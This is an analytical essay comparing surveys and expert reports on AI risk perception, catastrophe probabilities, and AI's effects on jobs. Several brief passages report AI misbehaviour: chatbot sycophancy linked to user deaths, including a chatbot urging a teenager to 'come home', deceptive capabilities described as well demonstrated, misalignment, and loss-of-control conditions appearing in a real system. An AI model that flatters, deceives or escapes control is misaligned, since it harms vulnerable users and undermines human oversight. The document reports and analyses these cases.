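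Brauner and colleagues also ran the regression across people, using each person's average over 15 statements. Risk and benefit then explained 82% of the variance in value among the public and 55% among the experts. These figures describe a person's overall attitude, so the fit for a single answer to a single statement would probably be worse. Brauner and colleagues also found that age, gender and readiness for technology and AI together explained only about 7% of the variance in how positively people saw AI. Older people saw more risk and less benefit, but the differences were small.

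### Where experts and the public part ways

The experts expected more of the predictions to come true than the public did, and they saw less risk and more benefit.

| Average over all statements | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | +25.2 | +12.7 |
| Risk | +19.3 | +34.7 |
| Benefit | +15.3 | −5.2 |
| Value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The two groups differed most on benefit, by about 20 points, and it was the only scale on which their averages were on opposite sides of the midpoint. But the experts' average value score was slightly negative too.

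Scores for single statements are much less reliable. Each person rated 15 of the 71 statements, so each statement got about 232 ratings from the public but only about 25 from experts. Individual ratings had a standard deviation of around 60 points, which gives a margin of error of roughly 8 points either way for a public score and 24 for an expert score. A gap of less than about 25 points between the public and experts on one statement could therefore easily be chance.

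Brauner and colleagues say the groups agree on the predictions about medical diagnosis and criminal misuse, and they name legal and political decisions as points of tension. Each cell below lists the experts' score first.

| Prediction | Likelihood | Benefit | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carries out medical diagnoses | +79.0 / +47.0 | +54.3 / +32.3 | +60.5 / +16.0 |
| Criminals misuse it | +90.5 / +67.7 | −61.9 / −27.0 | −92.1 / −66.1 |
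| Administers justice in legal matters | −6.2 / −28.7 | +22.2 / −26.0 | −12.3 / −43.3 |
| Makes political decisions | +4.0 / −17.0 | −5.3 / −31.3 | −29.3 / −50.2 |

Experts and the public both liked the idea of AI diagnosing illness, but their value scores were 44 points apart, a wider gap than for justice (31) or politics (21). The main dispute about AI in court is over its usefulness, since experts thought it would be useful and the public thought it would be useless. The value gap for politics is small enough to be due to chance. "Decides on medical treatments" is a better example of tension, with a value score of +38.5 among experts and −15.1 among the public. Perhaps people accept AI that gives a doctor a diagnosis but not AI that has the final say on treatment.

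Although the experts' averages were higher, they were gloomier than the public about some predictions. They gave "divides society" a value score of −78.1, against the public's −40.1. They gave "prefers certain groups of people", a fair description of algorithmic bias, a likelihood score of +66.7, against the public's +13.0. But the public thought it more likely that AI "can no longer be controlled by humans", giving this a likelihood score of +18.1, against the experts' −24.2. Both groups rated that outcome as bad, but only the public expected it. Across all 71 statements, the two groups agreed more about value (a correlation of 0.86) than about likelihood (0.73).

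Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight than the public does when judging the value of AI. When they compared individuals, the weight on risk was −0.195 for experts and −0.361 for the public. Benefit counted about three times as much as risk among experts and twice as much among the public. When they compared predictions, the weights on risk were almost the same, −0.483 for experts and −0.504 for the public, and experts differed mainly in giving more weight to benefit. So an expert who sees more risk in AI than other experts do isn't much more negative about it overall, but experts as a group lower their ratings of risky predictions about as much as the public does.

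The survey also defines "expert" loosely. The researchers invited about 450 people from their own networks and from the author lists of recent publications, and kept anyone with at least basic knowledge and more than a year of experience. Sixty-two of the 119 described themselves as having basic knowledge or being well informed rather than as experts. Half had published five papers or fewer. Brauner and colleagues advise against putting much weight on either group's likelihood scores, because experts usually forecast complex developments only slightly better than laypeople.

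### One country and one decade

The whole public sample and most of the experts were German. In *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception*, Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) gave the same 71 statements to 52 people in Germany and 60 in China. The Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI's benefits to society. They gave risk and benefit about equal weight (−0.463 and +0.484), while the Germans gave benefit about twice the weight of risk (+0.715 and −0.337). These results suggest that a Chinese map might look different, but there is too little data to draw one, because each statement got only about 11 German and 13 Chinese ratings, all from people the researchers could easily reach. Brauner and colleagues also cite a much larger survey in 20 countries, in which attitudes to AI depended mainly on age, gender and education.

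The fixed ten-year window also means that the map doesn't show when people expect each prediction to come true. Someone who thinks AI will run companies in eleven years should give the same answer as someone who thinks it never will, so "unexpected" covers both distant and impossible events. Criminals were already misusing AI when people rated that statement, so its high likelihood score partly reflects how many respondents knew this. The public gave its ratings no later than 2024, so "in 10 years" means about 2034, and reading the map as a picture of the next ten years is slightly wrong and becomes more so each year.

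The list also mixes capabilities, such as "is more intelligent than humans" and "can optimize itself", with effects, such as "destroys many jobs" and "leads to personal loneliness". To rate a capability as good or bad, participants had to imagine its effects, and two people who gave the same score may have imagined different ones. "Administers justice in legal matters" is a mixture, because it requires both a capable system and a legislature willing to hand over the courts. A participant who thought it unlikely may have doubted the technology or expected the legislature to refuse.

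*Particip-AI* (Mun, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) separated capabilities from effects by describing AI systems to 295 Americans and letting them think of the effects. One system was much like today's generative AI, and the other was far more capable and five to ten years away. Participants listed uses for both and picked the use they thought AI would change most. They then described and rated the benefits and harms of developing it, and of never developing it. Their expectations about not developing a use were a better predictor of whether they wanted it than their expectations about developing it. The Aachen survey didn't ask what would happen without each predicted development, so a low value score can't show whether people would rather do without that development altogether. But because participants in *Particip-AI* chose their own uses, their answers are hard to place on one map.

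### American answers over twenty years

Pew Research Center (2025) found a similar gap in expected benefit in the United States, where 76% of AI experts but only 24% of the public thought AI would benefit them personally. The public figures come from Pew's August 2024 survey of 5,410 adults. Most of the predictions in *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* are about the next 20 years. The table gives the share of each group that expected AI to have a positive impact.

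| Impact on | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| The United States as a whole | 56% | 17% |
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| News | 18% | 10% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

These percentages can't be compared directly with the German scores, because Pew counted how many people chose a positive answer, while the Aachen researchers averaged how positive the answers were. If everyone in a group were mildly positive, the group would get 100% in Pew's table but only +20 on the Aachen scale. Still, the pattern is much the same. The public in both countries was most hopeful about medicine, and both groups disliked what AI might do to the news. In the German survey, experts and the public gave "controls what messages we receive" almost identical value scores, −40.0 and −40.7.

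Experts' answers about jobs seem to conflict between the two surveys, but they can be consistent because Pew asked about the net change and the Aachen researchers asked about losses and gains separately. In Pew's survey, 64% of the public but only 39% of experts expected AI to lead to fewer jobs. In the German survey, experts found it at least as likely as the public did that AI would destroy many jobs (+56.5 against +45.7), but they also thought it would create many (+16.0), which the public doubted (−30.5).

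Pew also let people say they weren't sure. About 16% of the public chose this answer for AI's overall impact on the country, and 28% chose it for AI's impact on criminal justice. The German survey's six-point scale has no midpoint, so people who are unsure have to lean one way or the other. Some of the German hostility to AI in court may come from participants who had no real opinion.

Gender may account for part of the gap between experts and the public. Among Pew's experts, 63% of men and 36% of women expected AI to have a positive impact on the country. Of the 119 experts in the Aachen sample, 93 were men, so a more balanced group might have been less positive. The gap would probably have remained, though, since even the women among Pew's experts were about twice as likely as the public to expect a positive impact.

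The Aachen comparison appeared in the journal *AI & Society* in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap*, at least sixteen months after the public gave its answers.

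## Two expert surveys that rank harms over two, five and ten years

The German survey used a single ten-year window, while the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026) covers three dates. The Forum asked 1,302 people about 33 global risks in August and September 2025. Saeri and colleagues began their Delphi study at about the same time. It covers only the period to 2030 but gives probabilities.

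### Three ranks for AI

One of the Forum's 33 risks is "adverse outcomes of AI technologies", meaning any negative consequences of advances in AI, intended or not, for individuals, businesses, ecosystems or economies. It ranked 8th for 2026, 30th for the two years to 2028 and 5th for the ten years to 2036. These ranks are hard to read as a trend, because hardly anyone believes that AI will be a serious danger this year, a minor one until 2028 and a serious one again after that.

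For the 2026 rank, the Forum asked people to pick the one risk most likely to cause a global crisis. But for the other two dates, it asked them to rate the likely severity of each risk from 1 to 7, then ranked the averages.

Only 4% of respondents, about 52 people, picked AI for 2026. That was enough for eighth place because nearly a third of the votes went to armed conflict and "geoeconomic confrontation" (the use of tariffs, sanctions and similar tools against rivals), and the rest were spread thinly. When respondents pick a single risk, it can rank high if a small group feels strongly about it, even if everyone else ignores it. When they rate every risk, as they did for the two-year list, the risks that most people find fairly serious rank higher. Pollution was 24th for 2026 and 9th at two years, and online harms such as cyberbullying went from 32nd to 12th. People think cyberbullying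 is bad, but almost nobody would name it as the world's most likely crisis, so its higher rank at two years probably doesn't mean they expect it to get that much worse in a year.

The two-year and ten-year ranks come from the same question, so it's fair to compare them. AI's average severity rose from 3.50 at two years to 5.28 at ten. Respondents rated nearly every risk as worse at ten years, so part of this increase is general pessimism about the further future. But AI also climbed 25 places in the ranking, more than any other risk. Biodiversity loss climbed 24 places, and its score rose more than AI's.

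Ranks can make small differences in score look large. At ten years, geoeconomic confrontation ranked 19th, with an average score of 4.57 on a seven-point scale. That was 14 places below AI but only 0.71 points lower, or about 0.05 points per place.

The rating question also combines likelihood with severity, because respondents rate the "likely impact (severity)" of each risk. Someone who sees a 5% chance that AI will wreck the world economy by 2028 could answer 1, because it probably won't happen, or 6, because it would be terrible if it did. The climate panel's separate scales would keep these two judgements apart.

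### Why AI is 30th at two years

The World Economic Forum gives two possible reasons for the low two-year rank. Respondents may see AI's harms as still fairly distant, or as part of more current risks such as armed conflict and misinformation. Several harms that people often blame on AI have their own entries on the list.

| Risk | 2026 | Two years | Ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adverse outcomes of AI technologies | 8th | 30th | 5th |
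| Misinformation and disinformation | 5th | 2nd | 4th |
| Cyber insecurity | 9th | 6th | 8th |
| Lack of economic opportunity or unemployment | 11th | 13th | 14th |
| Censorship and surveillance | 28th | 14th | 15th |

The World Economic Forum discusses election deepfakes under misinformation and includes jobs lost to automation in its definition of the unemployment risk. A respondent who worried about deepfakes, AI-assisted hacking and layoffs could score three other entries high and the AI entry low.

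This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the list has the same separate entries at ten years, when AI ranks just behind misinformation. Respondents may expect AI to cause new kinds of harm by 2036 that don't fit under the other headings. The report's chapter on AI describes some possibilities, including people losing their sense of purpose and military AI escalating a conflict by mistake.

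Answers to another question in the survey support the idea that respondents see the harms as distant. The Forum asked about the outlook for technological risks as a whole, which avoids the problem of overlapping entries. 
For the next two years, 32% expected a calm or stable outlook, compared with 18% for the next ten years.

Between March and June 2025, the Forum also asked more than 11,000 executives in 116 economies to choose the five risks most likely to threaten their own country over the same two-year period. AI came first in three countries, including Germany, and was in the top five in 20. AI ranked 30th for the world but first for Germany partly because the questions differed. An executive who expects AI to hurt German industry can pick it as a national threat without expecting it to do much damage worldwide.

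The Forum's 1,302 respondents came from its network of decision-makers and thought leaders, with 38% from business and 24% from academia. They were experts in a broad sense, and the Forum didn't require them to know anything about AI, so their answers are better evidence of what well-connected people worry about than of what AI will do.

### How the Delphi study measured severity

Saeri and colleagues recruited people who work on AI risk. Participants needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The 272 who qualified came from 37 countries, although 79% were from Europe or North America. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds. Each person rated the severity of only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency.

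For each risk, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by late 2030. The scale covers ten areas, from physical injury to privacy, three of which are shown below.

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor violations |
| 2. Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Election interference |
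| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

A harm is catastrophic if it causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable intangible damage.

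Suppose an expert gives 10 points to negligible, 10 to minor, 30 to substantial, 30 to severe and 20 to catastrophic. The expert's estimated chance of catastrophe is 20%, and the mean severity is 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 5 = 3.4. Saeri and colleagues averaged both numbers across the experts.

They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments keep doing what they do now and add no further measures against AI risks. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic and cost-effective efforts to reduce those risks. These were the five most severe risks under business as usual, with the chance of catastrophe in both scenarios.

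| Risk | Raters | Mean severity | Business as usual (95% interval) | With mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 120 | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 68 | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 80 | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 71 | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | 5–10% |

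"Dangerous capabilities" are abilities such as deception or weapons design that could cause mass harm through misuse, accident or a system's own conflicting goals. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people deliberately using AI to do harm. "Competitive dynamics" refers to companies or states racing each other and releasing unsafe systems. "False information" covers only what AI produces or spreads by accident, because deliberate disinformation has its own entry.

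The intervals come from bootstrapping, which repeatedly draws new samples from the experts' answers and recalculates the average each time. They show how much the average might change with a different group of similar experts. They don't show how unsure each expert was, or how far the whole group might be from the truth.

The mean of 3.49 can't be compared directly with the Forum's 3.50 for AI at two years because the scales are different. The Forum's respondents rated AI a little below the middle of a seven-point scale, while the Delphi experts rated their top risks above the middle of a five-point scale.

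The five risks with the highest mean severity are also not all among the five most likely to be catastrophic. Raters gave AI misalignment, in which systems pursue goals that conflict with what people want, about a 17% chance of catastrophe, compared with 12.8% for false information. False information has a higher mean severity because its raters put more weight on the levels just below catastrophic.

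### The risks that stay above 10%

Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030. With mitigation, all 24 stayed above 5% and five stayed above 10%. Dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, and environmental harm were each at 12%, and power centralisation and "inequality and unemployment" were each at 11%.

The experts thought that environmental harm and unemployment were about as likely as AI-enabled weapons, such as bioweapons, to reach the top of the scale by 2030, assuming some effort to reduce these harms. This is surprising because people usually treat energy use and job losses as near, fairly certain and moderate in size. One expert explained the environmental harm by saying that large models and data centres will go on consuming energy. However, the estimate for environmental harm came from the smallest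 group of raters and depends heavily on what counts as a catastrophe.

Saeri and colleagues use 10% only as a reference level for comparing the risks, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk above or below that level. The count of 18 could therefore change if the scale were slightly different.

The experts also rated who is most vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for addressing it. For nearly all the risks, they rated AI users and the general public as highly or extremely vulnerable, and they assigned most of the responsibility to governments, regulators, standards bodies and the companies that develop general-purpose AI. They rated the vulnerability of computing power and data providers as low for most risks. The people who would bear a harm are therefore mostly not the people who could prevent it, which a single severity score can't show.

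### Why the percentages don't add up

It's tempting to combine the 18 estimates into one overall chance of catastrophe. Adding them gives at least 180%, which is impossible, because a future with two catastrophes gets counted twice. If the risks were independent, the right method would be to multiply the chances that each catastrophe does not happen. With 18 risks at exactly 10% each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

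1 − 0.9¹⁸ ≈ 0.85

or 85%.

But the risks aren't independent. Suppose a company hurries to beat a competitor and releases a model without enough testing. No regulator intervenes, and a terrorist uses the model to design a pathogen that kills two million people. This disaster could count under competitive dynamics, governance failure, dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. Saeri and colleagues say that an AI system helping to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both of the last two headings.

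If the less likely catastrophes happened only when the most likely one did, the overall chance would equal the largest single estimate, 21.5%. The 18 estimates are therefore compatible with an overall chance of about one in five, but also with a chance of 85% or more, since several of them are well above 10%.

Nobody on the panel estimated the overall chance, and different groups of experts rated different risks. The university's press release (GlobeNewswire, 2026) says the figures should not be aggregated. In the same release, Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, calls it "incredibly worrisome" that experts see a 10% chance of catastrophe in so many areas. A 21.5% chance in five years justifies some worry even if the risks overlap completely. But the number of areas adds little to that worry if many of them describe the same disaster.

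### What counts as a catastrophe

The scale treats a million deaths and $100 billion in losses as equally bad, or $100,000 per death. US regulators value a life at many times that amount when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the levels may not match across types of harm, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

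The financial threshold of $100 billion is also easy to reach. One expert pointed out that a million software engineers who earn $100,000 a year would lose that much if they were out of work for a year. That would count as a catastrophe even if AI made society as a whole much richer. Other experts spread the $100 billion over the study's five years and compared the resulting $20 billion a year with the current cost of cybercrime and scams. They concluded that AI-assisted crime had already passed the threshold. An expert who imagined a single disaster would have applied a much higher threshold.

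The threshold was $10 billion in pilot tests. Saeri and colleagues raised it because some risks already cause more damage than that each year, but they left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion. A $50 billion loss therefore fits no level on the scale, and one expert asked where to put it.

It's also unclear how much of a harm has to be due to AI. Another expert asked whether to count all the harm or only the harm beyond what would have happened without AI, and gave the example of a standard formula for estimating kidney function. The formula overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, so fewer of them get transplants and some die waiting. But the alternative might be an expensive blood test that their insurance doesn't cover, in which case dropping the formula might not save them. For the risk that AI-generated misinformation will destroy people's shared sense of reality,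 one expert cited the costs of the war in Ukraine, trade wars and the COVID pandemic. AI can't have caused more than a small part of these costs, but almost any estimate that counts them in full will reach $100 billion.

The 24th risk, which concerns the welfare and rights of AI systems, doesn't fit the scale because none of the ten areas includes harm to an AI system. Saeri and colleagues left it out of their charts and warn against taking its low ratings to mean that it doesn't matter.

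Neither survey asked people to rate benefits. The Forum mentions AI's potential in health and education, but a respondent who expected AI to cure diseases and destroy jobs could report only the lost jobs. The Delphi scale likewise counts the unemployed engineers' lost wages without subtracting what other people gain. Leaving out benefits is a serious omission for anyone who wants to know whether experts think AI will be good or bad overall, because in the German survey benefit was a better guide than risk to how people valued a prediction.

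### What mitigation means

Saeri and colleagues kept the mitigation scenario short because they thought a more specific one, such as spending a given percentage of GDP, would anchor the experts on a number whose practical meaning nobody knew. As a result, the experts imagined different policies. One who rated discrimination had in mind bias audits, more diverse training data and human oversight. Another, who rated power centralisation, assumed that mitigation would address safety but not competition, and so would do little to stop large companies from driving out small ones. That expert might have given a lower figure if the scenario had included antitrust action. A third objected to the word "cost-effective", arguing that nobody cuts corners on nuclear safety to save money.

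In the experts' estimates, mitigation reduced the chance of catastrophe by about ten percentage points for dangerous capabilities and for competitive dynamics, and by less for the risks that started lower. This may mean that the biggest risks are the easiest to reduce, or that efforts to reduce them have already begun. It may also just be arithmetic, because a risk of 9%, unlike one of 21.5%, can't fall by ten points. Saeri and colleagues say their design can't distinguish between these explanations. One expert also noted that people asked to adjust a probability may simply take off a round number like five or ten.

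Both figures are conditional. The experts estimated what would happen if the world did nothing more and what would happen if it made a reasonable effort. They did not estimate how likely either course is, so a forecast for 2030 would also need those probabilities.

### Why forecasters give much lower numbers

Saeri and colleagues report that people in forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The highest of these estimates is about one-sixtieth of the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities alone.

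Much of the gap must come from different definitions of catastrophe. One of the tournaments set its threshold at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of humanity, while the Delphi panel's threshold was only a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. An AI-designed virus that killed five million people would count as a catastrophe for the panel but not in that tournament. Financial losses, the easiest way to reach the panel's threshold, wouldn't count in the tournament at all.

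The gap may also reflect who was asked. In long-range forecasting research, specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than "superforecasters" (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. Some of the Delphi experts volunteered through a public form, and they may be more worried about AI risks than their colleagues. Each expert also rated only the risks in their own field, which may be the ones that worry them most. But a generalist may not know enough about cyberattacks or bioweapons to notice a new danger, and some of the tournament forecasts are several years old. Nobody has asked both groups the same question on the same date with the same threshold, so it's impossible to say how much of the gap comes from the definition and how much from the people.

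Saeri and colleagues defend their estimates by saying they are within an order of magnitude of those on forecasting platforms. That's a weak test, since a 20% estimate would pass even if the platform's forecast were 2%. The platform question they cite also uses a threshold of 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, so it covers a different set of events again.

They sensibly describe their percentages as summaries of what experts believe. But they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks, and cite guidelines for dam safety. Most of the AI estimates, however, are not based on anything comparable to the records engineers have of other dams. A government might still decide that a 10% chance estimated by worried specialists is too high to accept, but it would be acting on their judgement rather than on a measured failure rate.

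### How an average became "one in five" scientists

News reports on the study left out most of these qualifications. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (27 July 2026) put the chance that AI would acquire "dangerous weapons capabilities" or do mass harm at one in five over five years. This merges the 21.5% for dangerous capabilities with the 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. The chance of one or the other is between 21.5% and 42.5%, depending on how much they overlap, so "one in five" is right only if they overlap almost entirely. The article also mentions deaths possibly in the millions, but an outcome can count as a catastrophe on the Delphi scale without killing anyone.

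Three days earlier, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had given 12% for each of the two risks. Both articles used figures from the study, but the 12% is for the scenario with mitigation and the one in five is for business as usual. A reader who didn't know about the two scenarios might think the risk had risen sharply between the two articles.

International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (29 July 2026) was based on the later Axios article. The second half of its headline, "One In Five Think It Could Develop Dangerous Capabilities", turned the average probability into a share of the scientists. If 100 experts all see a 20% chance of catastrophe, the average is 20% and all of them think it could happen. If 20 are certain of catastrophe and 80 rule it out, the average is also 20%, but only one in five thinks it could happen. Saeri and colleagues report that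 the experts disagreed sharply about the probability of catastrophe, so the actual spread of views is probably somewhere between these extremes.

The headline also presented the number as the chance that AI would develop dangerous capabilities, when the experts had estimated the chance that such capabilities would lead to catastrophic harm. Many of the experts think AI already has some of these capabilities, and one comment in the study calls deceptive capabilities "well demonstrated".

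Further down, the article lists the five most severe risks with the correct percentages but calls them the "top five concerns". Saeri and colleagues asked about concerns in a separate question, in which everyone saw all 24 risks and chose up to three. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8%, followed by power centralisation (23.5%) and large-scale disinformation and surveillance (22.1%). These percentages are shares of people, so the newspaper could have correctly written that one in five experts named dangerous capabilities (21.6%) as a top concern.

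## Two international reports that sort effects by the evidence for them

Saeri and colleagues asked experts for probabilities, while two 2026 reports by groups of scientists focus more on how much is known about AI's effects. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) covers the risks of general-purpose AI (models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks). The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the United Nations set up, published a preliminary report on AI's benefits as well as its risks.

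### Who wrote the reports

The safety report grew out of Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley Park, where governments asked for a shared scientific assessment. More than 30 people wrote the 2026 edition. Experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations advised the writers, who had the final say. The reviewers included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, whose products the report assesses.

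Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the UN panel has 40 members who serve in a personal capacity for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or affiliation, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel must produce an annual report that does not prescribe policy.

| | Safety report | UN panel's preliminary report |
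|---|---|---|
| Published | 3 February 2026 | 1 July 2026 |
| Subject | Emerging risks of general-purpose AI | Benefits and risks of AI |
| Left out | Bias, environment, privacy, copyright | Military uses |

Tony Oweke, who represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, compares the UN's AI panel with its climate panel, the IPCC, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries, and each assessment takes six or seven years. The AI panel first met on 3 March 2026 and published its report less than four months later, without needing governments' approval. This makes the report more current but leaves less time for review. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry, because four members work mainly for large American technology companies.

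The two reports aren't independent of each other. Yoshua Bengio chaired the first and co-chairs the UN panel, two of the first report's senior advisers are also on the panel, and the panel cites the first report several times. Agreement between them should therefore count for less than agreement between two separate groups.

### From documented harms to theoretical ones

Bengio and colleagues distinguish risks that have already caused documented harm from those for which the evidence comes from laboratory studies, modelling or theory. Their chapters instead group risks by cause: malicious use, malfunctions and the "systemic" effects of widespread use. The table rearranges the main risks roughly by evidence, with the best documented at the top.

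| Risk | Evidence | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Scams, blackmail and fake intimate images | Many real cases | How common and severe they are |
| Cyberattacks | Real attacks by criminals and state-linked groups | Whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Unreliable answers | Errors in everyday use | How well tests predict them |
| Lost jobs | Early statistics, which conflict | How many jobs AI will destroy or create |
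| Weaker skills and judgement | Experiments and short studies | Long-term effects |
| Manipulation | Mostly experiments | How far real use will spread |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tests of what models know | How much practical obstacles still stop people |
| Loss of control | Laboratory tests and theory | Whether the behaviour carries over to more capable systems |

A documented harm may still be uncommon. Criminals are known to use AI for scams, for example, but there is little systematic data on how often they do so or how much damage these scams cause.

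Much of the evidence on biological weapons comes from inconclusive tests. In 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a weapon. This was a sensible precaution, but the developers had not found that the models would provide such help.

The two groups also describe some of the same harms differently. Bengio and colleagues mention isolated media reports of psychosis or suicide among chatbot users, and find no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health problem. The UN panel has a section on "fatalities linked to sycophancy", the tendency of chatbots to flatter users and agree with them. It describes lawsuits and a mother's testimony to the US Congress about her 14-year-old son, whose chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it shortly before his death. The deaths are documented, but the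 courts still have to decide how much the chatbots contributed to them.

Risks can also move up the table quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In July, the UN panel reported that advanced models had found previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. Firefox's developers fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. In September, according to the United Nations' *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel described the conditions for loss of control coming together in a real system rather than a laboratory.

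At an event that month, Bengio asked people to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", according to The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks*. Experts who agree on what is known can still disagree about what to extrapolate from it.

### Jobs as a test case

AI's effect on jobs is hard to classify, even though many people are measuring it. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that general-purpose AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. Economists call these jobs "exposed", meaning AI could technically do or help with some of their tasks. The estimate is about capability, so it doesn't predict how many people will lose work.

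National studies in the United States and Denmark found no relationship between AI and overall employment. Several other studies found that, since late 2022, employment has fallen among early-career workers in the jobs most exposed to AI but held steady or grown among older workers in the same jobs. On one online platform, writing jobs fell by 2% and writers' monthly earnings by 5.2% within four months of ChatGPT's release. Demand for freelance machine learning programmers rose by 24%.

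These findings are compatible. If young workers in exposed jobs make up 3% of the workforce and their employment falls by 15%, total employment falls by 0.45% (0.03 × 0.15), which is easy to miss among an economy's normal ups and downs.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used payroll records from ADP, the largest American payroll software provider. They found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI had fallen by 16% relative to less exposed ones, after allowing for shocks to individual firms. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI automates tasks rather than helping people do them, as we'd expect if AI were responsible. It also remained when they excluded technology firms, so a slump in that industry can't be the whole explanation.

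A revised version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* came out in August 2026. A Polish news article, Warszawa w Pigułce's *Sztuczna inteligencja nie musi powodować zwolnień. Wystarczy, że nie będzie pracy*, gives the new figures. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in more exposed jobs and rose by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). About half of that gap comes from growth in the less exposed jobs, and the study can't show how much of the rest is due to AI, so the figure doesn't mean that AI eliminated one in five of these jobs. Firms had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had.

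Other evidence from 2026 makes AI look less important:

- Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no spike in US graduates' unemployment in summer 2026. It didn't rise significantly relative to older graduates or young people without degrees, even when they counted people who wanted a job but weren't officially unemployed.
- In Canada, monthly hiring rates for people aged 15 to 29 fell from 4.0% to 3.3% in jobs with low exposure to AI, but only from 3.2% to 3.0% in jobs that AI could more easily replace. Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* quotes one of the researchers, who says that firms may have hired too many programmers during the pandemic.
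- A working paper from January 2026 dates the trouble to before ChatGPT. According to the Russian article *Рынок труда отреагировал на ИИ ещё до запуска ChatGPT* (2026), the risk of unemployment in exposed American occupations began to rise in early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out that November.

The American studies may conflict less than they seem. If a graduate can't find work as a programmer and takes a job in a shop, employment falls in an exposed occupation but unemployment doesn't rise. However, the decline's early start makes it hard to attribute all of it to ChatGPT, and the Canadian figures show that young people can have trouble finding work for other reasons.

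The UN panel contrasts the American decline among young workers with near-zero effects in Denmark, and takes this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the American figure covers one age group in exposed jobs and the Danish one covers workers more generally. The American study of overall employment also found no effect. The panel's warning about "AI washing", in which companies exaggerate AI's role, including as a reason for layoffs, is better supported.

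On the climate panel's scales, the evidence that AI is reducing hiring of young workers has probably risen from limited to medium during 2026, but agreement is still low.

Economists disagree even more about the future. Some expect new jobs to replace the lost ones, as happened after earlier waves of automation. The UN panel notes that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had kinds of jobs that did not exist in 1940. Others think this pattern will end if AI becomes cheaper than people at nearly every task, because it could then do the new jobs too. The panel cites one full-automation scenario in which output grows roughly tenfold while wages fall sharply. Current statistics can't settle this dispute because no economy has had AI that capable.

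### Three paths to 2030

In their summary, Bengio and colleagues say that AI progress could slow down or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. The main text splits the first of these possibilities in two, using scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD).

| Path | AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Slower: progress stalls | Fast at tasks that take people hours, but unreliable | Passenger aircraft speeds after 1960 |
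| Slower: progress slows | Useful assistants that struggle to learn new skills | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Steady | Expert collaborators that can do many month-long digital tasks | Decades of steady growth in chips' computing power |
| Faster | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

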